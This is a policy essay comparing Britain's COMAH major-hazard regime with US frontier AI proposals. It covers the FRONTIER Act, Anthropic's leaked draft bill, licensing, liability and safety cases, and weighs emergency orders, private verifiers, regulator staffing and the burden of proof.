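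The verifier would address the main weakness of SB 53, because it could criticise the framework itself. It would be a private organisation licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), it would have access to unredacted materials at any time.

After receiving the verifier's assessment, the developer would have 14 days to say how it would correct any problems. The verifier would then have seven days to give a signed opinion on whether the corrections were adequate. Within 30 days of receiving the assessment, the developer would have to send the Under Secretary the main findings and the opinion. This exchange resembles the COMAH authority's conclusions letter and the operator's reply, but would be much faster. However, the opinion would come from a private body, and the developer could release a model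 without waiting for it.

The bill's safety standard is also weaker than ALARP. Safeguards are acceptable if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so developers may leave more avoidable risk in place when a model is more useful. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model brings benefits of $20bn a year and an expected catastrophic loss of $2bn. A further safeguard would cost $50m a year and halve the expected loss. The model meets the bill's standard without the safeguard, because its $20bn benefit exceeds the $2bn expected loss. Under ALARP the developer would have to add the safeguard, because $50m is not grossly disproportionate to a saving of $1bn.

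The Secretary of Commerce would have to find an "imminent catastrophic risk" before issuing an order to stop a model. The bill defines this as a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1bn of property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The order could cover development and internal use as well as release, and could be limited to particular users or uses. Breaking the order could cost a company $10m a day, and anyone who wilfully broke it could go to prison for up to ten years.

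A provisional order would last at most 45 days. The developer would have ten days to apply for a hearing, and the Secretary 30 days to decide the matter. If both took the full time, the Secretary would have only five days to issue a final order before the provisional one lapsed. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding based on the facts at that time. These limits protect developers from an indefinite ban, but they suit an emergency better than a lasting defect such as poor security, because the government would have to make its case again after 90 days even if the developer had fixed nothing.

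Another gap in the bill is that the Secretary could make an emergency order only about a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 had stayed below that level, so an order could not cover them. The Under Secretary could raise the threshold by regulation but could not lower it, even though better training methods are a reason to do so.

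States could not fill this gap, because the bill would bar them from imposing new disclosure, auditing or incident-reporting duties on developers for catastrophic risk. It counts approval before release as an audit requirement, so California could not adopt its own version of COMAH. The bill that Obernolte and Trahan introduced sets no end date for this bar. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes their earlier draft, in which the bar would have lasted three years, and reports a safety group's complaint that the plan did too little.

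Congress has moved slowly. In September 2026, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page listed the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that month that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

### Anthropic's draft and the burden of proof

On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026) reports that the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1bn in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people.

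These thresholds are close to those in the FRONTIER Act, but the procedure is very different. The Commerce Department could not issue an order itself. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) explains that the department would have to petition a federal court and make its own detailed case, separate from any outside evaluator's findings. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would also have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public.

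| | COMAH | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who makes the order | The competent authority | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal court |
| What it must find | Seriously deficient safety measures | An imminent catastrophic risk | A foreseeable, imminent risk on a similar scale |
| What happens during a dispute | The order stays in force unless a tribunal suspends it | The order stays in force unless the Secretary or, once it is final, a court lifts it | There is no order until the court makes one |
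| How a tribunal or court reviews the facts | It forms its own view, with due regard to the inspector's expertise | It can set aside a final order that is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful | It decides without deference |

The lack of deference in Anthropic's draft is less unusual than its American critics might think, because the tribunal in the Chevron case also judged the facts for itself. The more important difference is that in Britain the dangerous activity stops before the case is argued, whereas under the draft it could continue until the government had persuaded a judge.

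The draft would also require the government to prove more than a COMAH-style regulator would have to. When Anthropic's biological classifiers were off on its contractor platforms, a COMAH-style regulator could have acted on the missing safeguard alone. Under the draft, the government would have had to show that the gap created an imminent risk of mass casualties. It would probably have lost, since Anthropic's later search found no clearly concerning misuse. The FRONTIER Act would create much the same difficulty, although the Secretary could at least act first.

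A simple calculation shows why the burden of proof matters most when nobody is sure. Stopping a model is worthwhile if

probability of the harm × size of the harm > cost of stopping

Suppose a three-month halt costs $200m and the harm, if it happened, would be $2bn. The halt is worthwhile if the probability of harm is above 10%. A court that wanted proof that the harm was more likely than not would wait until the probability was above 50%, and would let every model between the two thresholds keep running. The draft refers to a risk, not a certain disaster, so a judge might accept a lower probability. But the word "imminent" supports requiring a higher one, as does the instruction to weigh the harm the order would do. Hashim cites Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, who objects that the draft contains no instruction to weigh the harm of leaving the model alone.

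COMAH places part of the burden on the authority, which must give reasons for a prohibition and defend them if the operator appeals. But by then the operator has already had to explain in writing why its measures are sufficient, so the authority can look for flaws in that explanation without having to predict an accident from the outside.

Anthropic defended its draft as "sensible policies" and said it had been advocating them since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). There is a serious argument for involving a court, because a government that can shut down a model on its own authority could use that power against a company it dislikes. Hashim thinks Anthropic wrote the draft with its own treatment by the executive branch in mind. An independent judge is a reasonable protection against such abuse, but a rapid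 appeal after the order would also protect the company, without leaving a dangerous model running in the meantime.

Safety advocates reacted angrily to the draft, which they believed would make a dangerous model harder to stop (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft's language on overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. Hashim also considers the draft's provisions on company security, escaped models and automated AI research better than those in the FRONTIER Act.

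### Who could act as the competent authority?

A competent authority needs legal powers, enough skilled staff and access to the models. None of the obvious candidates has all three.

The UK AI Security Institute is strongest on skills. According to its recruitment pages in 2025, it had more than 100 technical staff and a budget of £66m a year, and leading developers have let it test models before release. But it is part of a government department and has no statutory powers, so it cannot demand documents, enter premises or serve notices.

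The EU AI Office has the legal powers, including the right to demand access to a model. In 2025 the Commission said the office had more than 125 staff, but they cover the whole AI Act as well as research and industrial policy, so only some of them could examine frontier models. The American equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small body within the Commerce Department. It tests models under voluntary agreements and cannot make binding rules.

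The number of staff needed is manageable. Suppose that ten developers each send two full reports and four short supplements a year. A full report occupies eight assessors for two months, and a supplement occupies four assessors for one month. The work comes to

10 × (2 × 8 × 2 + 4 × 4 × 1) = 480 person-months

or 40 assessors working full time, before any inspections. If each costs £250,000 a year with computing and overheads, the total is £10m. Charging developers by the hour, as COMAH does, would cost each about £1m a year, a trivial sum for a company that spends billions. Recruitment would be harder, because the same people could earn far more by working for the developers.

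Giving the institute enforcement powers might also make developers more guarded with it, because they currently share unreleased models with testers who can't penalise them. Britain could avoid some of this by copying the joint structure of the COMAH authority. The institute would test models and assess the technical argument, while an experienced enforcer such as HSE would handle inspections, notices and prosecutions. Developers would still be more guarded than they are now, because the institute would have to pass on what it found, but they would be unable to withhold a model.

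American legislators have tried to solve the shortage of staff with private verifiers. This brings in more expertise, but the developer chooses and hires the verifier. If six developers were large enough to need a verifier and three verifiers shared the work equally, each verifier would have two clients and could lose half its income from this work over an unwelcome report. COMAH operators also pay for their assessments, but they can't switch to a different regulator.

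The FRONTIER Act has some protections against this. A verifier must show that it is independent of the AI industry. It can lose its licence if the models it verified turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and the developer ignored its advice. But people harmed in a catastrophe could sue the verifier only for wilful misconduct, so its main incentive to verify carefully is the risk of losing its licence.

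Anthropic's draft has fewer safeguards. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, but Hashim writes that they could certify themselves and that the department could never set standards for them. In the same article, Charlie Bullock, of the legal research group LawAI, plausibly predicts that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits" at the lowest price.

### The argument for licensing

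Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a US Senate committee in May 2023 that a new agency should license the most capable models. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a licensing framework a few months later. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues wrote that governments must be prepared to license the development of exceptionally capable future systems.

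The best argument for requiring permission before release is that some mistakes cannot be undone. A regulator that wrongly holds back a safe model can allow its release a month later, but nobody can recall a dangerous model that the regulator wrongly approves once the developer publishes its weights. Because the second mistake is so much harder to reverse, it makes sense to require permission first and to refuse it when the evidence is unclear.

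One reply is that delay also causes losses that nobody can recover, since a model might have helped doctors to treat patients or engineers to repair vulnerable software in the meantime. A licensing body is likely to be too cautious, because an official who approves a dangerous model will face an inquiry, while hardly anyone will notice the benefits lost when an official refuses a safe one. This reply is convincing for a hosted model that the developer can restrict or withdraw, but much weaker for published weights or for a model that could help someone start an epidemic.

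Another reply is that a government may abuse its power to license, for example by refusing a licence because a company had criticised it, or by demanding changes that have nothing to do with safety. Legislators can reduce this danger by listing the permitted grounds for refusal, setting a deadline and providing a fast appeal. They cannot remove it, because a government can easily say that it is not yet satisfied with any frontier model, and that is difficult to disprove.

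Critics also warn that licensing protects established companies from new ones. Whether it does depends mostly on who needs a licence. An application that cost $5m to prepare would ruin many start-ups, but it would be only 0.5% of a $1bn AI development budget.

### The argument for general duties or liability

Opponents of licensing favor different alternatives. The Trump administration's order rules out mandatory licensing under its testing scheme and relies on cooperation. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have placed a general duty on developers to take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of critical harm, alongside more specific requirements. The law professor Gabriel Weil has argued for making developers strictly liable for harm, so that victims would not have to prove carelessness.

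These approaches let a company release a model as soon as it thinks the model is ready, and adopt a new safeguard without first revising a document. Supporters add that regulators know less about AI than the companies do, so an official's opinion before release is worth little.

Regulators do know less than developers, but this does not favour general duties as clearly as it seems to. An inspector or judge deciding whether a developer took reasonable care has the same disadvantage, and has to overcome it after the accident. A duty to demonstrate safety makes the developer, which knows more, explain its safety measures. The regulator still needs enough expertise to recognise a bad explanation, but this takes less expertise than writing a good one.

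Competition is a stronger objection, because a developer that waits two months for a regulator may lose customers to a rival in another country that doesn't have to wait. Applying the rule to every model sold in a large market reduces this problem, since foreign rivals have to follow it too, but it doesn't cover models that competitors abroad use only internally. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors try to avoid the trade-off. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Obernolte, Trahan says that the bill protects the public "without slowing the innovation that keeps America competitive". That is plausible because the bill doesn't make anyone wait, but for the same reason it will seldom prevent a bad release.

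Liability has a further weakness, because a company cannot pay more than it is worth. Suppose a company worth $200bn could adopt a precaution that cuts the yearly chance of a $2 trillion catastrophe by 1 in 1,000. The precaution is worth $2bn a year to society, but it saves the company at most 0.001 × $200bn = $200m a year, since bankruptcy caps its losses. Liability would give the company reason to spend at most a tenth of what the precaution is worth.

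Weil therefore proposes extra damages in smaller cases that do reach court, when the same failure could easily have caused a catastrophe. The company would then pay for the larger risk gradually, through these cases. This would help where victims can trace smaller accidents to the model, but not if the first serious accident were also the worst.

Liability and a safety report can work together. A COMAH operator owes the general duties in addition to submitting a safety report, and a report that shows what the company knew before an accident would help anyone suing it afterwards. This might tempt lawyers to write the report as vaguely as possible, which is a reason to let the regulator insist on detail.

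### The argument for safety cases and reports

Some researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK AI Security Institute support the intermediate position, and the York safety engineers hold a stricter version of it. Buhl and colleagues, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, stress its flexibility. If the developer has to argue for a result instead of following fixed rules, it can use whatever methods suit a new kind of system, and the law doesn't go out of date each time the technology changes. The approach also uses the developer's own money and expertise.

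A published framework states what a developer promises to do, while a safety report must at least include reasons to believe that promise. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) similarly calls for proof, warning against accepting AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith" instead of evidence that others can verify.

Feakins and colleagues report that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects". He would have developers concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that making a good safety case involves collecting evidence throughout development, and that his criticism applies to writing a justification at the end. Their reply describes good practice fairly, but a law has to deal with companies that fall short of it, and a company that wants to release a model next week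 has a strong incentive to write the justification at the end.

Some AI researchers suggest having someone else write a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous, so that a reviewer can compare it with the developer's safety case. This seems a good remedy for one-sided reports, and with so few developers, a regulator could afford to pay a separate team to argue against each report. Feakins and colleagues object that authorities such as the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, and that their inventors meant them to replace safety cases, not accompany them, but neither point shows that using both would fail for AI.

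Researchers also disagree about whether a regulator should turn arguments that have worked well into fixed standards. Feakins and colleagues oppose this because it would remove the flexibility that justified safety cases. COMAH suggests a compromise, since its operators can rely on recognised good practice for familiar hazards and have to argue from first principles only for the rest. If several developers had shown that a certain way of protecting model weights worked, a regulator could reasonably expect the others to match it or explain why not.

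Two objections are harder to answer. The first is that a regulator may be unable to tell whether a safety case is sound or merely persuasive. Buhl and colleagues accept that governments and companies still need to build the capacity to review safety cases, and that nobody yet knows how to assure the safety of much more dangerous systems. The second is that the public could get a false sense of security if the regulator replies without making a decision. A developer could announce that it had sent its report to the regulator, and many people would assume that the regulator had approved the model. Publishing the regulator's conclusions in plain language, including its criticisms, would reduce this risk.

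Few if any of these authors propose COMAH by name. Buhl and colleagues take nuclear power, aviation and autonomous vehicles as their main examples. Nuclear operators need a licence, and airliners need a certificate before they carry passengers, so someone who recommends safety cases with these industries in mind may be thinking of something close to licensing. A safety case's effect depends on who reads it and what they can do in response. Buhl and colleagues expect it to inform decisions by a company's board as well as by regulators. Under COMAH, the regulator must reply to a safety report but does not have to approve it, an arrangement that has hardly featured in the debate about AI.
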